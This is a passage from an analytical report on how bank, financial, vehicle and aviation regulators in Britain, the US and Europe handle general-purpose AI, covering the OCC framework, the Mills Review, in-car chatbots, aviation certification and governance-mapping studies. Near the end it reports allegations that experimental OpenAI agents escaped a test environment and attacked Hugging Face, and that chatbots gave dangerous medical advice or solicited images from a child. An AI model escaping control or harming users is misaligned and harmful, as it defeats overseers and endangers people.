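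The OCC also suggests basing the strength of controls on the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. That seems right, and it partly addresses a problem with the April exclusion, which treated two systems doing the same job differently because of how they worked.

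However, the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks, and the OCC plans to keep revising it. It belongs to the OCC alone, so it does not bind examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

There is a separate dispute over whether examiners can make a bank act on what they find. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. According to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance. Pape wrote this in September, before the OCC's framework appeared.

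Many of the hardest questions concern the companies that supply foundation models, which bank examiners oversee mainly through the banks that use them. Existing guidance on third parties covers the relationship with a supplier from planning and due diligence to contract terms, monitoring and termination. Federal regulators proposed a new version on 11 September (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and extended the comment period in November. A large bank can perhaps insist on notice before a supplier changes a model, but a small one probably has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

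### When does help with money become advice?

A bank examiner can ask about any tool the bank uses, but when a British consumer asks ChatGPT about a pension, there may be no supervised firm involved.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) explains when companies in Britain need FCA authorization. Sheldon Mills led the review at the request of the FCA's board, and it was published on 6 July 2026. Whatever technology a company uses, it needs authorization for listed activities only when it carries them on "by way of business", which roughly means continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury defines the regulatory perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes to it.

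Advice becomes a regulated activity when it amounts to a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance gives people information or narrows their options without making a personal recommendation. Explaining how to draw an income from a pension is guidance, but telling a 58-year-old with £80,000 in one scheme to move it to another is advice. Authorized firms can also get permission to offer "targeted support", which means recommendations on pensions and investments for groups of people with common characteristics. For example, a firm might suggest that customers with large cash savings and no debts consider investing, without tailoring the suggestion to any individual.

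These distinctions are fairly clear when a consumer talks to an adviser, but a conversation with a chatbot can move from one category to another within a few messages. Someone might ask what a drawdown pension is, mention their age, health and savings, and then ask what to do. The reply may look exactly like a personal recommendation, although neither the user nor the developer intended one. Mills notes that similar problems arise with mortgages, savings and debt.

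It remains unclear whether the developer would then need authorization. Mills describes publicly available language models as outside the regulatory perimeter, but elsewhere takes the more careful position of asking for a legal analysis of how the "by way of business" test applies to general-purpose tools. A company that charges a flat subscription for help with everything from recipes to pensions can reasonably argue that financial advice is not its business. That argument would be weaker if the company earned a fee whenever a user opened an account, or let a pension provider pay for better placement in its answers. Mills expects that referral fees, paid placement and similar arrangements could develop before oversight adapts.

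### How people use chatbots for money

The polling firm Yonder surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,026 British adults for the review. The FCA first ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds to help design the questions.

About two-thirds of the adults used AI, but among those who had carried out at least one financial task, only 16% used it for financial services, mainly to get information or suggestions. Use was higher for debt advice, pensions and investments than for routine products, so people seem to turn to AI most where a mistake could be expensive. Of those who used AI for financial services, 24% had uploaded personal data or documents.

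Around 26% of respondents trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. That is well above the 9% of consumers who use traditional financial advice, though people can trust a source without using it. Only about two in five people correctly identified the level of protection they would have if they took financial advice from such a tool. Someone who loses money by following a chatbot's suggestion may not have access to the formal routes to compensation.

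The same people were sceptical in other ways. Among AI users, 75% trusted AI to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. Mills sorted the respondents into four groups by their confidence with AI and their awareness of its limits. The "over reliant", 7% of the sample, lacked confidence in using AI but were relatively trusting of its answers. The "optimists", another 19%, were confident and uncritical, and Mills thought they underestimated the risks.

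Yonder also described three hypothetical services and asked who would probably or definitely use them. For AI that reviews a person's accounts and makes recommendations, 36% said they would. The share fell to 30% for AI that can also act but asks permission each time, and to 20% for AI that acts on its own within limits set in advance. Answers about hypothetical services are a poor guide to behaviour, and the figures don't show what answers people got from chatbots or whether anyone lost money.

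The review has very little evidence on how accurate the answers are. Debt advisers and consumer groups reported cases in which people had first asked a general-purpose AI service, received incorrect information, and then needed redirecting to a safer course. Mills points out that misinformation can keep influencing someone even after an adviser has corrected it. Debt advisers mostly meet people whose problems remain unsolved and would rarely hear from someone whose chatbot gave a good answer, so their reports cannot show how common the errors are.

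A systematic test of chatbots' financial answers would be more informative, particularly if it gave the same cases to a chatbot and to an authorized automated advice service. Real people would need to ask the questions, as they did in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment. Without such a test, regulators know that people use chatbots for serious decisions but not whether chatbots make those decisions better or worse.

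### Mills's call to review the perimeter

Mills concluded that the regulatory framework "remains fit for purpose". The firms and other organizations that responded to the review wanted to know how the existing framework applies as they use more AI, and did not ask for a different one.

The most relevant parts of that system are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals personally accountable for what happens in their part of a firm. Mills judged that both work well when AI assists a person who makes the final decision. They are harder to apply when AI acts continuously and the person only approves its actions or watches the results. It may then be difficult to show that the customer understood and agreed to each step, or that a manager did enough to prevent a failure.

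The regulatory perimeter comes under strain even before a chatbot carries out any transaction, because the chatbot can already influence a decision. The "fit for purpose" judgement therefore applies mainly to the rules for firms the FCA already supervises, and offers much less reassurance about companies the rules may not reach.

Mills therefore recommended that the FCA review the scale and effects of general-purpose language models outside the perimeter, and finish within three to six months. The review would look at how people use the models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm users might suffer, and how the law on advice, promotions and arranging deals applies to conversations with a model. The FCA would then clarify its guidance (which would not need legislation), ask the government to change the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

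The recommendation does not bind the FCA, whose board and executives decide whether to act on it. The FCA does not appear to have published any conclusions by early December. Mills's longer deadline is 6 January 2027, so it is too early to call this a failure to act.

Mills also looked at powers short of full authorization. Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can bring a specific activity under regulation without requiring every company that does it to be authorized. That could suit chatbots well, since a narrow rule might, for instance, require them to tell users they have no access to the financial ombudsman, without treating the developer as a financial adviser. Mills wants the FCA to have direct powers under this regime and some of the competition authority's current powers over digital markets.

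The Treasury can also designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The regulators then oversee the services those suppliers provide to financial firms. If a foundation model became important enough to British banks, its developer might qualify. But this regime addresses outages and other disruptions to firms, so designation would do little for someone who got bad pension advice from a chatbot that was working normally.

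### Do chatbots have an unfair advantage?

Most regulated firms that responded to the review were concerned about competing with general chatbots under unequal rules. An authorized firm that recommends a pension has to meet rules on suitability, promotions and customer outcomes, while a general chatbot may give similar help without any of these duties. Firms told the review that they could not offer the same kind of personalized support, even though they may already hold much of the information needed for a good answer. For example, a bank can see a customer's balance and spending but may have to limit itself to guidance or targeted support, whereas a chatbot tailors its reply to whatever the customer pastes in.

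The argument concerns consumer protection as well as the firms' profits. If consumers move from authorized services to chatbots because chatbots answer more freely, they lose the protection of the duties those services owe them. Participants in the MHRA's workshop had the same worry about regulated medical chatbots.

The complaint calls for some caution because it comes from companies that would gain if their competitors faced more rules, and the review does not show how much business they have lost. Mills had not observed technology companies trying to enter financial services as a core business. Authorized firms also have the advantages of offering customers a recognized route to redress and holding data that a chatbot has to ask for. Chatbot developers still have to comply with general consumer protection law, although Mills cites a Law Commission report which found that the law's effectiveness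 depends on the context and that it may need reform.

A more serious objection to widening the perimeter is that it could cut people off from useful guidance. Few people in Britain pay for financial advice, about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts, and only 30% of adults hold life insurance or income protection. A free explanation of compound interest or a pension statement could do a lot of good. If every tailored answer subjected the developer to the full rules on advice, the developer's easiest response would be to make the chatbot refuse to answer. Many people who can't afford an adviser would then have nobody to ask.

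This objection holds only if the answers are reasonably good, which nobody has established. It is also stronger for some answers than for others. Explaining a pension statement carries little risk and helps almost everyone, whereas recommending that someone give up a guaranteed pension could do permanent damage. A regulator could leave explanations alone and put duties on recommendations of particular products or irreversible decisions, but it would have to define those categories clearly enough for a developer to build them into a chatbot.

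The FCA could also narrow the gap by giving authorized firms more freedom. Mills suggests that, if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors, the FCA might adjust targeted support or other rules so that these firms can use it on a more individual basis. That would reduce the chatbots' advantage without restricting what they tell people. It would address the firms' complaint better than the consumer's, because it would not protect anyone who kept using a chatbot.

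### The four predictions in finance

Evidence from finance partly supports the prediction that regulators will neglect general-purpose AI where a developer can launch it without permission. An automated advice service needs authorization before it recommends a pension, but a general chatbot may give a similar recommendation without any financial regulator examining it. The chatbot therefore gets too little scrutiny if its answers amount to personal recommendations and carry similar risks. The FCA has studied the problem at length, so uncertainty about what falls within its remit explains the gap better than inattention does. The prediction fits American banks less well, because examiners began asking about AI within two months of the April exclusion. They were already visiting the banks and could add questions about a new tool without first establishing authority over it.

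There is little evidence of a penalty for general-purpose models. Neither the American guidance nor the British boundary puts these models in a queue for approval, so there are no review times to compare. Bankers did complain that uncertainty under the 2011 guidance delayed their projects, which resembles a penalty, but the agencies responded by excluding generative AI from the guidance that replaced it.

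There is also little sign of companies choosing their words to get lighter treatment, which was the prediction best supported by the evidence from health care. British financial law gives them less opportunity to do this because it applies based on what a service does, not its stated purpose. A developer can still design its chatbot to discuss "options" without recommending one. Depending on the conversation, that may be a real improvement for users or just a change of phrasing. In America, a bank could in theory escape the April guidance by replacing a conventional credit model with a generative one, but it would gain little because the guidance is unenforceable and the OCC's examiners now also have a framework for generative models.

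The last prediction, that clear guidance will reduce delay, is untested. American bankers and British firms both asked for clarity, which suggests they expect it to help. The OCC's framework is only a month old, and researchers would need to compare similar projects from before and after November to see whether banks now adopt these models faster.

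## How do transport regulators treat general-purpose models?

Transport regulators can oversee a language model through the car or aircraft that carries it, much as bank examiners can through the bank that uses it. The vehicle already has a purpose, so officials don't need to work out what the model is for. If a car drives through a red light, the road safety agency can pursue the manufacturer whether the fault lies in a foundation model, an ordinary program or a camera. Transport regulators should therefore have less trouble with general-purpose AI than medical or financial regulators, at least where the AI affects how the vehicle moves.

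### Approval before sale or recall after it

In the United States, NHTSA sets performance standards and carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The agency investigates if a vehicle on the road appears not to comply, and can then require a recall. European countries, including Britain, use type approval, in which an authority must approve a design before the manufacturer may sell vehicles built to it.

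Aviation regulators on both sides of the Atlantic require prior approval. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) describes an American process of up to eight phases, in which an airliner's maker must show that the design meets the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) airworthiness standards. According to *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), the process has taken years for electric air taxis and similar new aircraft, and Congress is considering a bill to speed it up.

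American regulators can begin scrutinizing a vehicle after it is already in service. Tesla certified its Cybercab, a driverless car without the usual human controls, and put it into commercial service in Austin, Texas, before NHTSA opened an inquiry into the certification. The agency is asking, among other things, whether Tesla decided for itself that some standards do not apply to such a car. Several standards assume a human driver, and NHTSA is rewriting the ones on items such as brake pedals and rear-view mirrors. These standards fit the Cybercab poorly because it lacks those controls, so the problem would exist even if a much simpler program drove the car.

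Comparing the two systems gives a rough test of the predictions that regulators neglect general-purpose AI when companies can launch it without permission and delay it when they need permission.

### A chatbot in the dashboard

*Tesla brings Grok AI chatbot to cars in the U.K. and Europe* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog Growthyweb, reported in February that Tesla was adding Grok, xAI's general chatbot, to its British and European cars. Some North American Teslas already had it. Because Tesla builds Grok into the car, the chatbot probably counts as vehicle equipment within NHTSA's authority.

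Neither NHTSA nor any European vehicle authority appears to have published an examination of a general-purpose chatbot in a car. The closest precedent is the investigation NHTSA opened in 2021 into Passenger Play, a feature that let people play video games on the screen of a moving Tesla, in an estimated 580,000 cars (Hetzner (2021), in *Highway safety regulators open probe into Tesla's controversial in-car video game feature*). The agency did not need a rule about games to open a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, of how much the feature could distract a driver. It could presumably do the same with a chatbot that draws a driver into a long argument.

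The risk may be smaller with a chatbot, since a driver can talk and still watch the road. According to Growthyweb, Mike Nelson, a lawyer and automotive safety researcher who has Grok in his Tesla, told reporters that he enjoys it but worries about distraction. Researchers could test whether talking to a chatbot is more distracting than talking to a passenger, and a regulator would need the answer before calling the feature a defect.

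Other risks of an in-car chatbot have nothing to do with driving. The same blog repeats a Canadian mother's complaint to the broadcaster CBC that Grok asked her son for nude images after he had used it to joke about soccer players. This is one family's account, reported third-hand. If accurate, it describes a serious failure that a road safety agency has no obvious reason to investigate, because the car worked normally. An online safety or data protection authority might have to deal with it, and parents would be wrong to assume that officials have checked everything in a new car.

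Type approval seems to have made little difference to the use of general-purpose AI in cars. Tesla needed approval to sell its cars in Europe, but that approval covers the systems listed in vehicle regulations, such as brakes, steering and lights. A chatbot's conversation does not appear to be one of them. A carmaker can therefore add general-purpose AI to a type-approved car about as freely as to a self-certified one, as long as the AI does not affect a regulated function.

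The case of Grok, the in-car chatbot, is consistent with the prediction of neglect, but it does not show that regulators scrutinize the chatbot too little. The fairest comparison is with older voice assistants that only change the music or set a destination. If regulators have not examined those assistants for distraction either, they are not treating Grok differently, although it invites longer and less predictable conversations. Regulators did investigate the games, but they are a more obvious hazard because they put moving pictures in front of the driver.

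The distinction between the assistant and the driving system may not last. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that owners will be able to direct the car by talking to Grok, for instance by telling it to drop passengers at an entrance and then park far away (TechDefused's *Elon Musk is adding a voice interface to Full Self-Driving*). His announcement is weak evidence that Tesla will deliver this. But if a misunderstood sentence could change where a car goes, the chatbot would be part of the driving system, and NHTSA would have a much stronger reason to examine it.

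### Driving systems built on general models

A developer can also take a foundation model trained on text and images from the internet, train it further on driving, and let it control the car. The model may already recognize things that rarely appear in driving data, such as a handwritten detour sign. It may also have faults that nobody looked for because they seemed unrelated to driving.

The main international rules date from 24 June 2026, when a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One text, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), sets uniform provisions for approving passenger and goods vehicles with automated driving systems, and suits countries that use type approval. The other is a technical regulation that countries, including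 those with self-certification, can build into their own rules. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed it jointly, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

The technical regulation has no single pass mark. It relies on a "safety case", which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what the manufacturer has to do:

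- run a safety management system, meaning a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards
- test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- document a safety case showing that the system can handle the whole task of driving
- monitor the vehicles after release and report problems.

These requirements concern how a car drives, so they should apply equally to one that runs on an adapted language model and one that runs on purpose-built software. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach. It requires authorization in advance and judges safety against the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

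The model's origin could still matter indirectly, because a manufacturer that buys its foundation model would face the same trouble with missing documentation and suppliers' updates as the maker of a medical product. Either problem could weaken the manufacturer's safety case. This is an inference from the structure of the rules. No authority in Britain, the United States or the UN forum's other member countries appears to have published an assessment of a driving system built on a general model, so there is no record of officials treating one differently.

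NHTSA's investigations also focus on behaviour. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, concerns allegations that cars using the company's Full Self-Driving software made manoeuvres that may have broken traffic laws. The agency planned to assess whether the software detects and responds properly to signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it gives the driver adequate warning. Tesla's software is not a clear example of a general-purpose model, but NHTSA could ask the same questions of a company that used one.

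Self-certification has not led NHTSA to neglect driving software. In March 2026 the agency escalated another Tesla investigation, opened in 2024, into nine crashes in which the software did not quickly alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor conditions (AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature*). But this scrutiny comes only after the software has been on public roads for some time, and it depends on what the agency hears about. In June 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to NHTSA that a Reuters investigation had exposed "dangerous gaps" in its collection of safety data on autonomous vehicles (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Markey is a critic of Tesla's claims about its software, but missing data would affect the agency's view of any driving system, whatever model it used.

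The best test of the two predictions would compare how long the same driving system took to reach the road in Europe and in the United States, and how many faults regulators found before and after it did. This comparison is not yet possible because the UN rules take effect only in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The technical regulation took about ten years to finalize, which suggests that prior approval can cause delay before anyone applies, while officials work out what to approve. But any developer of driverless cars who needed those rules had to wait for them, whether or not the software came from a general model.

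### Which kinds of machine learning can fly?

Aviation regulators care how software works. In conventional aircraft software, engineers write down what the system must do and trace each part of the code to one of those requirements. They then run tests and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Neither the tracing nor the coverage measurement works well for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from numbers it learned from data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and prove almost nothing.

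Regulators have responded by starting with the simplest methods and the least dangerous jobs. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if the model learned from labelled examples and finished learning before it was installed. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard that industry and regulators are writing together, has the same limits.

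The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes between "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA expects existing performance-based rules to be adequate for learned AI, though engineers will need new ways to show compliance. Learning AI remains a research topic and may need new regulations.

The FAA works out the details one project at a time. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a function at level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The company described to the FAA the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The two then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the rules. The FAA did not relax its standards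 even though the network was a small part of a larger system.

### Are language models in or out?

EASA's draft guidance covers large language models, but its proposed rules do not yet. The rules, proposed in November 2025, cover supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels. They leave generative AI for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The guidance is a draft of EASA's latest concept paper, which was published in June 2026 and is not binding. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of its opening chapters, the draft explicitly includes large language models and would allow off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on how critical their function is.

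The same summary quotes EASA as placing artificial general intelligence beyond "what can presently be certified". Artificial general intelligence here means a hypothetical machine that could do anything, not today's general-purpose models. EASA would still expect an applicant to narrow a general-purpose model to one job. In a paper prepared for a September conference, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what task the system supports, where its limits lie and what people should not use it for. The applicant therefore has to define the model's purpose, as a bank does under the OCC's framework.

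The FAA does not appear to have taken a public position on language models in aircraft. A model that stays fixed after training would count as learned AI, so the roadmap's main distinction does not rule it out. The greater obstacle is the evidence an applicant must supply. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects the applicant's data to cover the whole range of valid inputs. Collins could define that range for an altitude adviser, but nobody can define it for a chatbot that accepts any sentence. A developer might get around this by restricting the model to a short list of commands, but that would remove most of the reason for using a general model.

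A disagreement between EASA and the FAA could matter a great deal to anyone who wants to install a model from an outside supplier. EASA's framework gives a lot of weight to how the developer selected and labelled the training data, which a company renting a foundation model often cannot find out. The FAA is concerned that the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA's approach seems more favourable to general-purpose models, because a company can measure a model's behaviour without knowing how it was trained. But testing alone may miss a rare failure that examining the training data would have revealed.

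Aviation may adopt language models sooner for work on the ground than in flight. EASA's conference paper says that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A model that drafts a document for an engineer to check line by line could fall under this exception, which resembles the MHRA's exception for some note-taking tools. The safety of this exception depends on how well people check the output, and the paper warns that people may trust a system's output too much.

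### How long approval has taken

EASA's timetable has slipped, or at least become less certain. In October 2024 its AI programme manager said that the agency's framework would enable the first certification, in 2025, of an AI system that assists a human operator (Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. EASA did not mention any in its September 2026 account of its recent AI work. The committee writing the joint standard received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. By June the target had moved to the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026). EASA's own rules are also unfinished. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to comments on its first proposal,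 and that a second, for particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

This supports the prediction that prior approval leads to delay, but gives little reason to attribute the delay to category spanning. The systems in the queue are narrow. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway overrun warnings and traffic detection as the likely first applications. These systems have to wait because they learned their behaviour from data and regulators have not yet agreed how to check it. Stern's pioneer medical devices also waited longer, although each had a clear purpose. Generative AI is further back in the queue, but no developer appears to have publicly sought approval for a language model in a cockpit, so there is no review time to compare with that of a narrow system.

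The FAA's roadmap acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing AI to market, which fits the prediction that clear guidance would shorten the wait. Caution can also do harm if it delays a system that would have prevented accidents. According to the mefby summary, EASA's draft concept paper proposes to allow for this by lowering the required assurance by one level when an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic.

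## Is general-purpose AI under-scrutinized overall?

Nobody appears to have measured whether general-purpose AI products get more or less official scrutiny overall than single-purpose ones. The evidence from health, finance and transport is mostly British or American, and those sectors cover only part of what people use general-purpose AI for. Two studies from 2026 partly fill this gap by counting official documents about AI, but they don't compare the two kinds of product or count the investigations and lawsuits that the makers of general chatbots faced in the autumn of 2026.

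On the available evidence, general chatbots get less scrutiny than specialized tools before release, at least in health and consumer finance. The most popular chatbots may well get more scrutiny than specialized tools after release.

### How often federal documents mention each sector

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, examined 684 US federal documents on AI from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The documents date from January 2020 to 20 January 2026 and include bills and other proposals as well as enacted laws, executive orders and agency documents.

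The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored how fully each document covered 14 sectors and 24 kinds of AI risk. A sector got the lowest score if the document never mentioned it and the middle score for a brief mention. The top score required an explicit description of measures, controls or obligations, typically in several dedicated sentences.

The researchers turned these scores into two measures. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a sector, and depth is the share of those mentions that received the top score.

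| Sector | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 36 | 39% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 67 | 39% |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 145 | 21% | 56 | 39% |
| National security | 415 | 61% | 282 | 68% |

Of the 684 federal documents, 93 mention AI in finance, a breadth of 14%, and 36 of those 93 treat it in any detail, a depth of 39%. That means about 5% of all the documents treat AI in finance in any detail, compared with 41% for national security. Finance, health and transport have almost identical depth, so they differ mainly in how often the documents mention them. The transport row is a rough guide to cars and aircraft because it also includes shops, warehouses and power companies.

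### Comparing coverage with experts' ratings

Low coverage would matter less in a sector where AI could do little damage, so the researchers compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts. Over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, the experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. Finance received a median rating of 5, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks.

For each combination of a sector and a risk, Hung and colleagues calculated an "attention divergence":

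divergence = (v − 1)/4 − s,

where v is the experts' rating and s is the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. The first term converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. Experts gave finance a 5 for fraud and scams, which becomes 1, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance. The divergence is therefore 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A negative number would mean that a sector got more coverage than its rating suggested.

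The researchers then combined each sector's 24 divergences into one score, using a kind of average that gives extra weight to large gaps. Finance had the largest gap. On a second score, which gives less credit for passing mentions, finance and health care had the two largest gaps.

The score cannot show whether officials are neglecting finance and health care. A sector with a middle rating of 3 has to appear in half of the documents on a risk to avoid a positive gap, and a sector with a 5 has to appear in every one. Few documents cover that many sectors, so most gaps are positive "by construction", as the researchers acknowledge. They present the scores as a ranking of sectors, not as a measure of how much regulation is missing.

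Even the ranking is hard to interpret, because the archive leaves out most laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. The FDA, for example, reviews AI devices under its general definition of a medical device. A regulator with broad existing powers has less need to publish anything new about AI, so its sector could rank badly because the older rules work. This is a serious possibility because finance and health care are both heavily regulated.

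The study also gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and a proposal Congress never passed the same weight as a law in force. The choice of language model was based on a trial that compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents. The January 2026 cutoff excludes the April guidance for banks, the FDA's August discussion paper and the OCC's November framework.

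The study's biggest limitation for general-purpose AI is that it covers AI of every kind. A document about software that reads X-rays counts as coverage of health care, just as one about chatbots does. The rankings therefore don't measure how much officials examined chatbots, and health care could rank well even if officials ignored chatbots.

### Risks that fit an existing category

The researchers also observed that risks that fit an established regulatory category, such as privacy or security, tended to get more attention than risks that didn't. Security weaknesses in AI systems appear in 332 documents and threats to privacy in 184. Nine documents mention risks from interactions between AI agents, and only one of them covers these risks in detail, although experts thought several sectors were highly vulnerable to them. If a shopping agent and a bank's agent together empty someone's account,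 it may be unclear which company is at fault, let alone which regulator should investigate.

This resembles neglect, since officials seem to write less about problems that nobody is responsible for. But the researchers noticed the pattern when discussing their results, and had not sorted the risks into established and new ones beforehand to test for a difference.

Some of their own figures don't fit the pattern. Failures of AI governance appear in 267 documents and competitive races between developers in 251, though neither is a traditional regulatory category. Established categories don't reliably get more detail either. Only 26% of the documents that mention privacy risks and 22% of those that mention security weaknesses treat them in detail, compared with 33% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, a much newer concern. Risks from interacting agents are also new and highly technical,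 so lawmakers may not have addressed them yet.

### Rules for general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions

A second count, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), deals specifically with general-purpose AI. It covers jurisdictions that influence how AI is used but have no developer of the most advanced models. The sample includes the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China.

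As of 30 July 2026, a search had found 101 relevant laws, bills, guidance documents and strategies. These contained 382 provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

Of the 101 documents, 25 govern a single sector, and they contain 97 of the provisions. Financial services has the most provisions, with 21. Health has eight, all from Singapore. Transport is not among the nine sectors represented, but the researchers also don't list it among the sectors they checked and found empty. Half of the jurisdictions have no sectoral documents on general-purpose AI.

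Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions concern evaluating the foundation model itself, three in Singapore and one in Britain, and no regulator can enforce any of them. The enforceable provisions apply to systems already running inside a supervised organization. A bank that installs a chatbot may therefore have duties that the chatbot's developer does not.

Britain has 44 of the provisions, but none imposes a legal duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Twelve are legally binding, all of them in the Online Safety Act or the Crime and Policing Act.

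Sectoral rules also keep reporting triggers that legislators designed for older problems. A financial firm may have to report a suspicious transaction, a data breach or a service outage. If its chatbot wrongly persuaded a thousand customers to give up guaranteed pensions, the firm might have nothing to report, because that might involve none of the three. Schwab and colleagues also found an exception in Israel, where the anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. Regulators can sometimes update an old trigger without new legislation.

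This is better evidence of a gap than the American study, because it concerns general-purpose AI and shows where the duties stop. But it reveals little about how much examination takes place, because the researchers recorded legal powers, not staff, budgets or inspections. They also counted only rules that define general-purpose AI or address its particular risks, so they left out ordinary medical device laws even if a regulator could use them against a chatbot.

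Guidance can be stricter in practice than its text suggests. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Financial regulators' guidance can have similar force, since a bank that ignores it can expect questions at the next supervisory meeting. The researchers also chose their 20 jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

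### Enforcers whose powers cross sectors

A company whose chatbot falls outside every sectoral regulator's remit can still break general laws. Consumer protection law prohibits companies from misleading people or treating them unfairly, and data protection law governs how companies handle personal information. Neither requires an official to decide whether the product is a medical device or a financial adviser.

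On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. Iowa also says the company failed to warn users properly (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Iowa's petition cites parents who say their teenage son died from taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe.

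State attorneys general are asking courts to judge medical answers that the FDA has never reviewed. Texas has brought a similar case over harmful advice, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Federal officials were already investigating when the eight states sued. On the same day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cites an unnamed source who said the agency wanted records of security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and that the agency launched its investigation in the summer. The reports don't mention any request for evidence that the companies' medical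 or financial answers are accurate.

Cross-sector enforcers can also examine a model before it has any users. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An experimental model has no declared purpose, so a medical or financial regulator had no obvious way to intervene. California instead relied on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

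In Europe, data protection authorities have continued the kind of work that Italy began with ChatGPT in 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) reported that its dealings with companies over AI increased significantly between 2021 and 2025, partly because of generative AI. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training models on information that the company's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The regulator got a quick result, but its request concerned where the data came from, not whether the agent gave good advice.

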